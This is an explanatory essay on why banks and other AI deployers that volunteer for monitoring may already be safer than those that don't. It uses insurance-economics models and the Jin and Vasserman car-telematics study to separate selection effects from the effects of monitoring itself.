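# Selection effects when AI deployers opt in to voluntary monitoring

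## What does it mean for a monitoring programme to attract the already safe?

In a voluntary monitoring programme for artificial intelligence, an organisation that runs an AI system lets an outsider, such as an insurer, auditor, regulator or industry body, see how the system behaves, though no law requires it to. Because joining is a choice, members and non-members may differ before monitoring begins. If careful organisations sign up and careless ones stay away, members will have fewer accidents even if the monitoring does nothing to prevent them, and nobody will be monitoring the systems most likely to do harm.

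The organisations in question are deployers, which put AI systems to use. Some are also developers, which build the underlying models, but many only deploy what others have built. A bank, for example, might give its customer service to an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text. The agent would look up accounts, explain fees, freeze lost cards and perhaps pay refunds. Banks have begun to let a regulator look at customer-facing AI. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group to enter AI Live Testing, a scheme run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. Barclays and UBS followed in a second group of eight, which the FCA (2026) announced in April. Projects in the second group include credit-score insights for consumers and payments made by agents.

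The most detailed record an outsider could monitor at such a bank is the agent's activity log, which records what the customer typed, what the agent wrote while reasoning, and each tool call (a command to another program). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a support agent that normally checks a customer's order history but sometimes reaches a limit on the number of lookups and gives generic advice instead. The customer sees only a vague answer, but a log of tool calls would show the failed lookup.

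Part of this record exists before anyone volunteers. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google already record usage of the models they serve, including how much text goes in and comes out. A model provider could share much more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists signals that would interest a bank's insurer: which model version the bank runs, whether the provider's content filter is on, how often the provider blocks a request, how often the agent takes consequential actions such as moving money, and whether the checkpoints for human approval trigger as designed. Automatic records like these are called telemetry.

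Incident reports and audit findings come from people. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, defines an AI incident broadly as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Part of an audit consists of plain questions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the assessor asks an organisation's leaders who is monitoring the system, how they track incidents, and what would make them shut it down.

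The law already requires some monitoring. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes the European Union's AI Act, under which a system classed as high-risk must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Its deployer must also assign competent, trained people to oversee it. Monitoring is voluntary where it goes beyond these duties. For example, a bank whose agent falls outside the high-risk class may decline to keep detailed logs, and a bank that has such logs anyway may still decline to show them to an insurer.

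### What the programmes ask for and what they give back

Under shared telemetry, the bank lets its model provider or cloud host send usage records to a third party, typically an insurer. This is still mostly a plan for AI deployers. Trout and colleagues expect frequent audits first and data partnerships later, which is roughly how cyber insurance developed. The bank would have less paperwork and pay a price based on actual use, so a firm with one small document tool would no longer subsidise a firm with many customer-service agents.

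Audit and certification take more effort and give the bank something to reassure customers with. Standards differ a lot in what they demand. For invented answers, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, only requires an organisation to define and document its own checks. AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents, prescribes particular safeguards and requires outside tests every quarter for certification. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for the company that maintains AIUC-1. A certificate can also speed up an insurance application, and some reformers want the law to presume that the holder took due care.

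Incident reporting demands less work from deployers than other monitoring, but they also benefit less from it. A bank that reports its agent's failures to a shared database could learn most of the same lessons by just reading other people's reports. It is unsurprising, then, that existing databases contain limited information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor do not require participation, and Ezell and colleagues add that voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning. Trout and colleagues want an American database that would at least offer anonymity, like NASA's aviation reporting system.

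Insurance tied to monitoring offers a financial reward, though the precedents so far concern ordinary firms. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Trout and colleagues urge AI insurers to adjust premiums for safeguards in the same way.

Actual schemes do not always fit one of these categories. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, published in January 2026, the regulator and a technical contractor review a firm's governance, pre-launch tests and plans for monitoring outcomes, and may ask for monitoring data once the system is live. The firm gets technical help and regulatory advice, possibly including a rule waiver. The terms state that the process is neither an audit nor a certification.

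### Why "adverse" changes its meaning

Monitored and unmonitored deployers can have different accident rates for three reasons. A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the programme affected anyone. A monitoring effect is a change in a deployer's conduct caused by being monitored, as when a bank starts reading its agent's transcripts because an auditor will ask about them. Moral hazard is also a change in conduct, in which a deployer takes less care because someone else bears the loss or cannot see what it does. A bank whose insurance policy refunds every customer the agent misleads has less reason to pay staff to check the agent. Insurers like monitoring partly because it lets them notice such lapses.

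The term "adverse selection" can mislead here, because in ordinary insurance it means that riskier customers are more likely to buy cover, whereas a monitoring programme can attract the safer ones. Trout and colleagues fear that AI insurers would attract the bad risks, while responsible firms would correctly judge the price too high for them and stay out. For example, a bank that knows its agent often misquotes overdraft fees will want a policy more than a rival whose agent rarely does. But if a free programme offers to share the same two banks' logs with an outsider, the rival will be keener to join, because its logs would show that its agent rarely makes this mistake, while the first bank's would reveal its errors.

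The literature does not distinguish between the two situations. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "adverse selection" for Edelman's 2009 finding that websites with a particular privacy certificate were less trustworthy than websites without one, although the certified sites were joining a scheme, not buying insurance. Brundage and colleagues use the phrase for a third situation, a market in which careful AI developers pay for safety while careless ones make the same claims more cheaply.

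In a monitoring programme, selection is advantageous if safer deployers are more likely to join and adverse if riskier ones are, as in ordinary insurance. Advantageous selection gives the programme safer members, but it is no reassurance to the public, because the riskier deployers are the ones outside. Insurance tied to monitoring both attracts and deters riskier deployers. An error-prone bank, for example, wants the cover but dislikes the logging. Which effect is stronger depends on the terms of the offer.

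### Six incidents against ten

Suppose a programme's members have 6 incidents per 1,000 deployments and non-members have 10. These numbers are invented, but reports on voluntary schemes often contain similar pairs. The difference alone would not show that monitoring prevents four in every ten incidents, because members may already have been safer when they joined.

That conclusion needs a third number, which nobody can observe: the rate that members would have had if the programme had never existed. Call it *m*. As long as the programme leaves non-members as they were, the gap splits exactly in two:

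10 − 6 = (10 − *m*) + (*m* − 6)

The first bracket is the selection effect and the second is the monitoring effect. Any value of *m* gives the same gap of 4. The table shows four possibilities for a programme that covers 20,000 deployments.

| Members' rate without the programme (*m*) | Selection effect | Monitoring effect | Incidents prevented among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
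| 10 | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| 12 | −2 | 6 | 120 |

In the first row, the gap is entirely due to selection, because the programme attracted careful deployers without making them any safer. Paying or forcing more firms to join would not improve safety, and a regulator would do better to spend the money on inspecting or restraining the outsiders directly. In the third row, the gap is entirely due to monitoring, and the case for expansion is strong. If 80,000 outside deployments responded as the members did, bringing them in would prevent another 320 incidents. In the second row, selection and monitoring both contribute to the gap, and the same expansion would prevent half as many incidents. The last row shows adverse selection, where the members began as the riskier group, so the raw gap understates what the programme achieved.

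An insurer doesn't need to care much which row is true, because members cost less to cover in all of them. A discount for members therefore makes sense even if monitoring doesn't change their behaviour. A customer choosing between two banks doesn't much need to know either. A government that wants fewer incidents does, because a scheme can succeed commercially without reducing them.

The non-members' count of 10 may also be too low. Trout and colleagues observe that agents often fail silently, carrying on as normal while producing plausible but wrong answers, and a bank that keeps no logs will miss many of those failures. New members may therefore appear to get worse simply because they have started keeping logs.

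Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic computer security, provides a real example of such a gap from outside AI. In February 2026 a UK government press release, *Businesses urged to "lock the door" on cyber criminals*, reported that insurance claims by certified organisations were 92% lower, "proving it works". An earlier evaluation commissioned by the government's science and technology department, DSIT, was much more careful. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, and its findings suggested selection. Holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the security controls in place without the certificate, and the evaluators noted that such organisations "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure". Holders were also more worried about attacks, scoring 5.8 on a ten-point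 scale against 3.7 for the organisations that had never been certified.

Selection may not explain all of the 92%, but the evaluation's figures don't show how much of it the certificate caused. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35% of holders, was that government contracts required it, and a firm that joins for a contract need not be unusually careful. The evaluation also cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based weaknesses examined. That is good evidence that the controls work, but it doesn't show how many holders would have lacked them without certification. The evaluators considered surveying firms before and after certification, which would have shown more about how firms changed, but they compared holders with outsiders because it was quicker.

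### Three separate questions

Both deployers and regulators can decide who joins a voluntary monitoring programme. Firms choose whether to apply for the FCA's AI Live Testing, but they must also meet what A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) calls "competitive selection criteria". The FCA asks applicants to have identified the risks of their system, carried out some tests before launch and shown that principles of AI governance shaped its design. These requirements are sensible for a trial on real customers, but they make a bank that has done no testing unlikely to get in. A low incident rate among participants would therefore be weak evidence that the scheme had made them safer.

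Whether joining changes deployers' behaviour is a separate question. Careful deployers may be the first to volunteer and still improve once they are monitored, or they may have so little left to fix that monitoring adds nothing. Car insurers face the same question with telematics, the devices and phone apps that record how a car is driven and report it to the insurer.

Deployers who could have joined but did not remain unmonitored, and this group can be very large. When the evaluation of Cyber Essentials came out in 2024, The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, counted just over 31,000 certified organisations among more than 5 million eligible ones, fewer than 1%. The invented programme covers a much larger share, with 20,000 deployments inside and 80,000 outside, but those outside still account for 800 of the 920 incidents. If the gap in incident rates is all selection, the programme has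 only sorted a population averaging 9.2 incidents per 1,000 into a group at 6 and a group at 10, without changing the total. Brundage and colleagues, writing about audits of AI developers, add that partial participation can do active harm, because the responsible companies carry the cost of the audits while the public remains exposed to the weakest firms in the industry.

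## When would safe deployers volunteer first, and when would risky ones?

A deployer's risk affects its decision to join in two opposite ways. An error-prone bank has more to lose from exposure than a careful one, but it also benefits more from any legal protection that comes with membership, such as a presumption that it took due care. A small model shows when each effect is stronger.

Let *r* be a deployer's yearly risk of a serious incident, in per cent. The deployer joins if

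*B* − *K* + (*S* − *P*)*r* > 0

*B* is a flat reward for members, such as a discount or a badge that impresses customers. *K* is the burden of being monitored, which includes fees, staff time and dislike of outside scrutiny. *P* is the penalty a deployer expects for each point of risk that monitoring exposes, perhaps through a higher premium or closer attention from a regulator. *S* is the value, per point of risk, of any legal protection that members gain. The model assumes that monitoring doesn't change a deployer's risk, so any difference in risk between members and non-members comes from selection.

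Deployers 1 to 5 are hypothetical banks with risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, respectively. The table shows how they respond to three invented offers, with all amounts in thousands of pounds a year.

| Offer | *B* | *K* | *P* | *S* | Gain from joining | Who joins | Members' average risk | Non-members' average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest reward | 35 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 25 − 10*r* | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
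| Larger reward | 55 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 45 − 10*r* | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Legal protection | 0 | 35 | 10 | 25 | 15*r* − 35 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1.5 |

With the modest reward, deployer 1 gains 15 and deployer 2 gains 5 by joining, but deployer 3 would lose 5 and stays out. This is advantageous selection, because only the two safest deployers join. The larger reward also brings in deployers 3 and 4. They are riskier than the existing members but safer than deployer 5, so average risk rises both inside and outside the programme, even though no deployer has become riskier.

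The amount of total risk that the programme monitors is a more useful measure of its success than its members' incident rate or the gap between members and non-members. The five deployers have 15 points of risk between them, of which members account for 3 under the modest reward and 10 under the larger one. Judging by the members' incident rate would make the larger reward look harmful, and the gap is 2.5 points under both rewards, so it can't be used to compare them.

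The legal protection attracts the riskier deployers instead. Deployers 1 and 2 have too few incidents for it to outweigh the burden of being monitored, while deployer 5 gains 40. This is adverse selection, and the members would rank badly in any league table, but the three members now account for 12 of the 15 points. This membership is better than the two safest banks for a regulator who wants to watch the most dangerous systems, provided the protection doesn't make the members careless.

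More generally, when *P* exceeds *S*, deployers join if their risk is below (*B* − *K*)/(*P* − *S*), which is 2.5 for the modest reward and 4.5 for the larger one. When *S* exceeds *P*, they join if their risk is above (*K* − *B*)/(*S* − *P*), or about 2.3 for the legal protection. If *S* equals *P*, either everyone joins or nobody does, regardless of risk. Everyone also joins if the protection outweighs the penalty and the reward covers the cost of being watched. Adverse selection therefore requires the cost of being watched to exceed the reward, as well as protection that outweighs the penalty.

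### Why the risky buy protection

The legal-protection offer works much like ordinary insurance. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account of adverse selection, starts with used cars, whose owners know their quality while buyers do not. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and that an owner values a car at its quality while a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car ought to find a buyer. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and a buyer values it at 0.75. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the best of the remaining cars leave the market. At any price *p*, buyers value the average car on offer at only 3*p*/4, so no trade takes place.

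Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. As the premium rises, healthier people drop their cover, and those who remain are increasingly sure they will need it. The same thing happens in the five-deployer model if the organiser of the legal-protection scheme raises its fee after seeing many incidents among its members. Deployer 3 leaves when *K* rises from 35 to 50, and only deployer 5 is left when it reaches 65.

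Akerlof's figures for older Americans don't quite fit this story, though. In a 1956 survey, insured men over 65 had average medical expenses of $70, against $80 for uninsured men of the same age. If sicker men had been more likely to buy insurance, the insured should have spent more. Akerlof suspected that insurers were turning older people away, and noted that group policies favour the healthy because people generally have to be fit to hold a job. An organiser's choice of whom to admit can thus outweigh applicants' choices about whether to join. A monitoring scheme that vets its applicants, as the FCA does, could end up with safe members even if its benefits appealed mostly to risky deployers.

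Insurers can also let customers sort themselves. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) considered high-risk and low-risk customers whom insurers cannot tell apart. A single policy for everybody cannot last. A rival can offer slightly less cover for a slightly lower premium, and low-risk customers will switch because they expect to claim less often and so lose less from the reduced cover. The original policy then has only high-risk customers and loses money. If the market settles at all, high-risk customers buy full cover at a price that reflects their risk. Low-risk customers pay a lower rate but get only partial cover, reduced only as much as needed to keep high-risk customers from choosing the same policy.

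In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model of insurance, low-risk customers accept partial cover to get a better rate. Accepting monitoring could similarly separate safe deployers from risky ones in a market for AI insurance. If an insurer offered one policy with shared logs and a more expensive one without, a bank with a safe agent would mind sharing logs less than a bank with a risky one, so the insurer could learn something from the bank's choice before any data arrived. But in the model, low-risk customers are worse off than they would be if there were no high-risk customers, and the high-risk customers gain nothing from that loss.

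The market in this model may never settle. If high-risk customers are few, an insurer can win over everyone with a single policy, but a rival can then undercut it. *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, 2018) shows that a stable outcome always exists if firms and customers can choose what information to disclose.

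### Why the careful join

Under the modest reward, safe deployers join because they have less to fear from exposure. Advantageous selection can also arise without a penalty. Hemenway (1992), in *Propitious Selection in Insurance*, argued that some people avoid risk in everything they do, so they take precautions and buy insurance, while risk seekers tend to do neither. In survey data, drivers with liability cover were less likely to drink and drive than those without it, and more likely to look after their health. Insurance that appeals to cautious people can therefore end up with low-risk customers, even though risky drivers would benefit more from it.

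Caution is only one trait that could have this effect. According to *Sources of Advantageous Selection*, any private information that goes along with both more insurance cover and lower risk can produce it. For AI deployers, good record-keeping is an obvious candidate. A bank that already logs every tool call can find its agent's mistakes sooner and share its logs with little extra work.

The model can include this by making the cost of joining rise with risk. Suppose there is no penalty and no legal protection, the reward is 10, and joining costs 4 for each point of risk because riskier banks have messier records to put in order. Deployers 1 and 2 join and the other three stay out, as under the modest reward, but the remedy would differ. Under the modest reward, a promise not to punish what the logs reveal would bring in all five banks. That promise would not bring in banks that stay out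 because their records are messy, and free logging software would help them more.

Low insurance premiums can also attract careless customers. In the model in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001), people who tolerate risk take few precautions and are not keen to insure, but safer customers keep premiums low enough to attract them. The marginal entrant, who joins only because the terms improved slightly, is then riskier than the existing members, as deployers 3 and 4 were. De Meza and Webb find that a tax on insurance can leave everyone better off by driving the reckless customers out. For a monitoring programme with a public purpose, however, reckless deployers are the most important participants to keep.

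Advantageous selection can also be hard to see in the data. Robinson, Sloan and Eldred (2018), in *Advantageous Selection, Moral Hazard, and Insurer Sorting on Risk*, surveyed people in four American states who both drove and drank alcohol. Drivers with more insurance were neither more nor less likely to have accidents. The researchers attribute this to safer drivers choosing more cover while having more cover made drivers less careful, so that the two effects cancelled out. They also attribute part of the selection to insurers, which sorted customers by traits they could observe. Monitoring ought to make deployers more careful, so under advantageous selection both effects would usually make a monitoring programme's members look better.

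### When silence becomes bad news

So far each deployer has weighed only its own costs and benefits. But when safe deployers join, outsiders can also learn something about the ones that don't. Suppose an insurer knows that the five banks have risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 but not which bank has which risk, so it charges each the average, 3. A bank can prove its own risk, at a cost of 1.2 in the same units, and the insurer then bases its price on that risk alone.

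| Still silent | Price for the silent | Cost to the safest of them if it reveals | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 | Deployer 1 reveals |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 | Deployer 2 reveals |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 | Deployer 3 stays silent |

At the start, deployer 2 would rather pay 3 than 3.2. It changes its mind only because deployer 1's departure raises the price for everyone else. Economists call this process unravelling. Here it stops after two steps, with deployer 3 paying more than its risk warrants and deployer 5 paying less.

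If proof had been free, deployers 3 and 4 would also have revealed, and the insurer would have known that the last silent bank was deployer 5. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the logic with a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If a box is labeled "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Grossman shows that this reasoning holds even if the seller has no competitors.

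Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. If this logic held for AI deployers, a voluntary programme would need no reward, because staying out would be as damaging as publishing a bad record.

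But the result needs strong assumptions. Disclosure must be free and easy to check, the seller must know the truth, and the buyer must know that the seller knows it. Even a small cost can keep the riskiest deployers hidden, because unravelling reaches them last and each step offers less to gain than the one before. In the example, revealing saves deployer 1 2 points before costs, while deployer 2 saves 1.5, deployer 3 saves 1, and deployer 4 saves 0.5. A cost of 0.7 would therefore leave deployers 4 and 5 hidden, and a cost above 2 would stop anyone from revealing.

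### What stops the chain in practice

Dislike of being watched can also deter volunteers. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American car insurer and concluded that drivers' reluctance to be monitored keeps the pool of drivers who decline monitoring from unravelling. Competition also helps prevent unravelling, because an insurer that raised its price for unmonitored drivers would lose them to rivals.

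Some rival insurers may even prefer customers who decline monitoring. *Effects of Monitoring Technology on the Insurance Market* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) models two insurers and shows that one firm's use of in-car monitoring can benefit both, because they target different drivers and compete less fiercely. The second firm may have no reason to adopt monitoring even if the technology is free. An AI insurer that asks for no logs could likewise build a business insuring deployers that would rather not share them.

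Unravelling also depends on somebody noticing which deployers stay out and penalising them. Most of a bank's customers don't know which monitoring programmes it could have joined. When a programme is small, staying out is only weak evidence of risk. Suppose deployers have an average risk of 3 points, and 1% of them, each with a risk of 1, join and prove it. The average for everyone else rises only to 3.02. Cyber Essentials, which has certified fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations, would put similarly little pressure on the rest.

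A deployer may also join and show only what flatters it. Milgrom's full-disclosure result holds only if the buyer can check a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". When the buyer in his model can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, an auditor with time to read 50 of an agent's 10,000 conversations should expect the best 50 if the bank chooses them. Milgrom's buyer allows for this by assuming that the unreported facts are no better than the worst of those reported. It is safer for the auditor to pick the conversations.

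Finally, deployers can show that a product is good without monitoring. Grossman points out that a seller who cannot cheaply prove quality can offer a warranty instead. A bank could promise to refund every customer whom its agent misleads about a fee, which would cost little if the agent is accurate. With a full warranty, the customer no longer needs to know how good the agent is. A bank with such a promise may have little use for a monitoring badge, so its absence from the programme would not be a bad sign. However, the promise works only for failures that someone can later observe, and AI agents often fail without anyone noticing.

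### Deployers with nothing to prove

In the modest-reward example, the safest deployer gained most from joining, but a bank that customers already trust may gain less from a badge. If the reward is worth only 15 to deployer 1 but still 35 to the others, only deployer 2 joins. The programme then misses the safest bank as well as the three riskiest.

Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, go further and argue that a signal can make the best look worse. In their example, applicants at a job interview have a productivity of 400, 700 or 900, and all but the weakest have good school grades to mention. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who praises the strongest applicants, criticises the weakest, and is equally likely to praise or criticise those in the middle.

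Suppose the interviewer believes that only middling applicants mention their grades. A middling applicant who mentions them is valued at 700. One who keeps quiet has an even chance of being valued at 900 or 400, which averages 650, so mentioning them is better. The strongest applicants can count on a good reference, so they are valued at 900 if they keep quiet. Feltovich and colleagues call their silence countersignalling.

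They tested the idea in a game with students, mostly from the University of Pittsburgh. Each player had a high, medium or low skill level and chose whether to earn a good grade. Each also had a test score, which was random in some sessions and informative about skill in others. High-skill players nearly always chose the good grade at first. By rounds 10 to 12, they still did so 95% of the time when the score was random, but only 56% of the time when it was informative. These results only partly support the theory, because it predicted 0% in the informative sessions and because medium-skill players had also become less likely to choose the good grade there than in the random sessions.

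Countersignalling needs outside evidence that already separates the best deployers from the worst. Little such evidence exists for AI agents, because public incident databases are thin and a bank's reputation rests mostly on things other than how its agents behave. Several of Britain's best-known banks have joined the FCA's AI Live Testing, which suggests that a strong reputation doesn't always stop deployers from volunteering. But participants also get practical help, so the scheme may appeal even to banks that see no point in signalling that they are safe.

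### Deployers that do not know their own risk

All of these models give less clear predictions if deployers are unsure how risky they are. Rothschild and Stiglitz considered this problem for insurance, using the example of people who know that drinking raises the chance of an accident on average but not how much it affects them personally. Their conclusions still hold as long as people's estimates of their own risk are right on average. Selection can occur even when everyone believes they face the same risk, if safe and risky people differ in something else that affects what they buy, such as how much they dislike risk.

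Risky deployers can stay silent without being identified when other deployers don't know their own risk, because the insurer cannot tell a bank that is hiding a bad record from one that has no record. The unravelling example changes if we add five banks, with an average risk of 3, that have never measured their risk and so cannot prove anything. If proof is free for the original five, deployers 1, 2 and 3 reveal in turn, which leaves deployers 4 and 5 in a pool with the five uninformed banks. The pool's average risk is 24/7, or about 3.4, so deployer 4 has no reason to reveal its risk of 4, and the chain stops.

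Errors in a particular direction can have a larger effect. A bank that keeps no logs may think itself safe, while a bank that logs everything sees each mistake and may think itself worse than average. In the example with the modest reward, if deployer 5 believes its risk is 2 and deployer 2 believes its risk is 3, deployer 5 joins and deployer 2 stays out. The members are then deployers 1 and 5, and average risk is 3 among both members and non-members, so there is no selection effect on average.

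Deployer 5 may not remain a member. Once it learns its true risk from monitoring, it finds that membership costs it 25 a year, which is a good reason to leave. If it leaves, deployer 1 is the only member, the non-members average 3.5, and a gap of 2.5 points has opened without any bank becoming safer.

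## Do safer drivers choose to be monitored?

The best evidence on who volunteers for monitoring comes from car insurance, where insurers can count the accidents of both drivers who accept a tracking device and those who refuse one. Jin and Vasserman studied a major American insurer that launched the industry's first large monitoring programme, using its records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined drove even more safely while the device was in the car, but most drivers turned the offer down.

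### A single offer to new customers

The insurer offered monitoring only to new customers, just before showing them its prices. A driver who accepted got a small device in the post, plugged it into the car and had until the end of the fifth month to collect 100 to 150 days of driving. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking. Drivers knew what it recorded, but the insurer did not tell them exactly how it used the recordings to set a discount. During monitoring, it gave them feedback such as text messages or beeps from the device after bad driving.

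Drivers got an average of 4.6% off their first six months for joining. At renewal, the insurer adjusted the price according to each driver's score. This adjustment carried over to later renewals and averaged a discount of about 7%, though a poor score could raise the price. On the average liability premium of $380 for six months, the joining discount was worth about $17 and the renewal discount about $27 in the next six months. Drivers who declined monitoring faced the same base price as those who accepted.

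Depending on the state and year, 10–20% of new customers finished the programme. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all of them during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told drivers what discount to expect and let them leave without penalty. Drivers who left later got the largest surcharge. Jin and Vasserman therefore count dropouts as drivers who refused, and the dropouts' claim rate was indeed only 4% lower than that of drivers who never joined. The imaginary bank that joined because it underestimated its own risk would also have left during the grace period, once it learned the truth. A grace period makes joining less daunting, but it also lets members with disappointing results leave before anyone judges the programme. A free trial of log sharing for AI deployers could have the same effect.

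### Splitting the gap in two

Monitored drivers had fewer accidents than unmonitored ones. Jin and Vasserman could separate selection from the effect of monitoring because monitoring was temporary. The gap in accidents would stay the same after the device came out if it came entirely from selection, and would disappear if it came entirely from monitoring.

They studied liability claims, which are harder to leave unreported because they involve another party. The table shows the claim rates that their estimates imply, per 1,000 drivers over six months, before adjusting for age, car or driving record.

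| | During the monitoring period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored drivers | 45 | 44 |
| Monitored drivers | 32 | 39 |
| Gap | 13 | 5 |

Monitored drivers made 7 more claims per 1,000 after the device was removed than before. Over the same period, the rate for unmonitored drivers fell by 1. If the monitored drivers' rate would also have fallen by 1 had they kept the device, monitoring had been preventing 8 claims per 1,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another.

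Jin and Vasserman then compared drivers who looked alike to the insurer, by controlling for the characteristics it used to set prices. The gap during monitoring became 14 claims per 1,000, of which 9, or 64%, disappeared once the device was removed. The remaining 5 are the selection effect. This uses the claim rate after monitoring as an estimate of *m*, the members' rate without the programme.

Later data support this reading. In each of the three six-month periods after monitoring ended, the formerly monitored drivers made 4 or 5 fewer claims per 1,000 than the others, with no sign of the gap narrowing. This lasting difference could also mean that monitoring had permanently taught people to drive better, in which case some of the apparent selection would be a benefit of the programme. Jin and Vasserman tested for such learning using drivers' past speeding violations and found no clear evidence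 of it.

The study's best-known result is that volunteers became 30% safer while they were monitored. These drivers had 9 fewer claims per 1,000 during the monitoring period than afterward, a 23% reduction. But the average driver who finished the program had the device in the car for only 142 days, or about 78% of a six-month period. Dividing 23% by 0.78 gives 29.5%, the expected reduction from a full six months of monitoring if the effect is proportional to the time monitored.

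The size of the selection effect is less certain. Five claims per 1,000 is about 11% of the unmonitored drivers' rate, but Jin and Vasserman report that finishers were 22% safer than unmonitored drivers in the six months after monitoring. Their full model of drivers' choices, estimated on customers in three midwestern states, puts selection at 21%. A simpler version, which assumed that dislike of monitoring did not depend on hidden risk, gave 7% but fitted the data worse. All of these estimates imply that safer drivers were more likely to join.

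Some of the volunteers were unsafe drivers. Jin and Vasserman divided the drivers who completed monitoring into five groups by score. The best group went on to make 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst made 40% more. An outsider who knew only that a driver had completed monitoring would underestimate the risk of the worst group. The score was especially useful because the average driver makes only about one liability claim in ten years, so a few years without a claim are weak evidence of safety. Serious failures of AI systems may be similarly rare at any one deployer. If so, knowing that a deployer had joined a monitoring programme would be a poor substitute for examining its logs.

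### Why most drivers refused

In Jin and Vasserman's model, the average driver has to expect a gain of $93, or 12% of a year's premium, before accepting monitoring. The typical first-year discount was about $44. Jin and Vasserman infer the $93 from how many people turned down an offer that looked financially attractive, so the figure includes everything that might have put them off. Some may have disliked losing privacy or having to drive carefully, while others may have misunderstood the offer.

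Safer drivers minded monitoring less, so selection was stronger than the financial rewards alone would have made it. Drivers who were older, better educated or had newer cars also minded it less. None of these traits is the same as driving well, so some good drivers stayed out because they disliked monitoring more than they valued the discount.

Privacy can affect whether drivers agree to be monitored. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu's *Privacy Concerns, Economic Benefits, and Consumer Decisions*, another study of an American insurer, followed more than 130,000 people who asked for a quote between 2012 and 2014. About 30% signed up for monitoring, which could earn them a permanent discount of up to 25%. This is higher than Jin and Vasserman's 10–20%, partly because it includes people who signed up but didn't finish. During the study, the insurer promised to limit its use and storage of location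 data. The researchers estimate that the promise increased sign-ups by about 10%, but it made no significant difference to whether existing members stayed.

A widely reported data breach at Target, an American retailer, seems to have made monitored customers more likely to quit, although their insurer wasn't involved. People who leave a programme for a reason like this aren't revealing anything about how they drive. Similarly, a bank that refuses to share its AI agent's logs may be hiding mistakes, or it may just be worried about its customers' conversations leaking.

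Because so many customers refused monitoring, the unmonitored pool was unlikely to unravel. If 15% of customers join, and their claim rate without monitoring would be 40 per 1,000 compared with 45 for the rest, their departure raises the pool's average from 44.25 to 45, an increase of less than 2%.

The insurer did not raise prices for unmonitored drivers, mainly because some state regulators objected to price increases. But Jin and Vasserman's simulations suggest that it would have gained little by doing so. To maximise profit, it would have added a surcharge of only 2.7% for drivers who declined monitoring and raised the discount for joining from 4.6% to 22.1%. Even then, the monitored share of the whole market would have risen only from 3.0% to 4.4%. This is good for drivers who value their privacy, but it means an insurer relying on market pressure would leave most drivers unmonitored.

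The programme was nonetheless profitable. Compared with a market without monitoring, it was worth $11.60 a year to the average driver and $7.90 per driver to the insurer, while rivals lost $6.20, partly because the insurer could attract their safest customers. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) attributes about two-thirds of the $13.30 net gain to safer driving. The insurer's profit depended on keeping the scores to itself. In another simulation, a rule forcing it to share them with competitors cut the best joining discount from 22.1% to 8.3%, because rivals could then attract the drivers it had paid to monitor. An AI insurer might face the same problem if a regulator required it to publish what it learned from deployers' logs.

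### How far the 30% applies

The 30% reduction is an average for people who chose monitoring and completed it. Jin and Vasserman warn that drivers who refused may be less able to change how they drive, so the effect on the whole population would probably be smaller. They don't use their results to predict what would happen if monitoring became compulsory or much more common. Applying the 30% figure to all unmonitored drivers would be a mistake, and applying it to AI deployers would be a bigger one.

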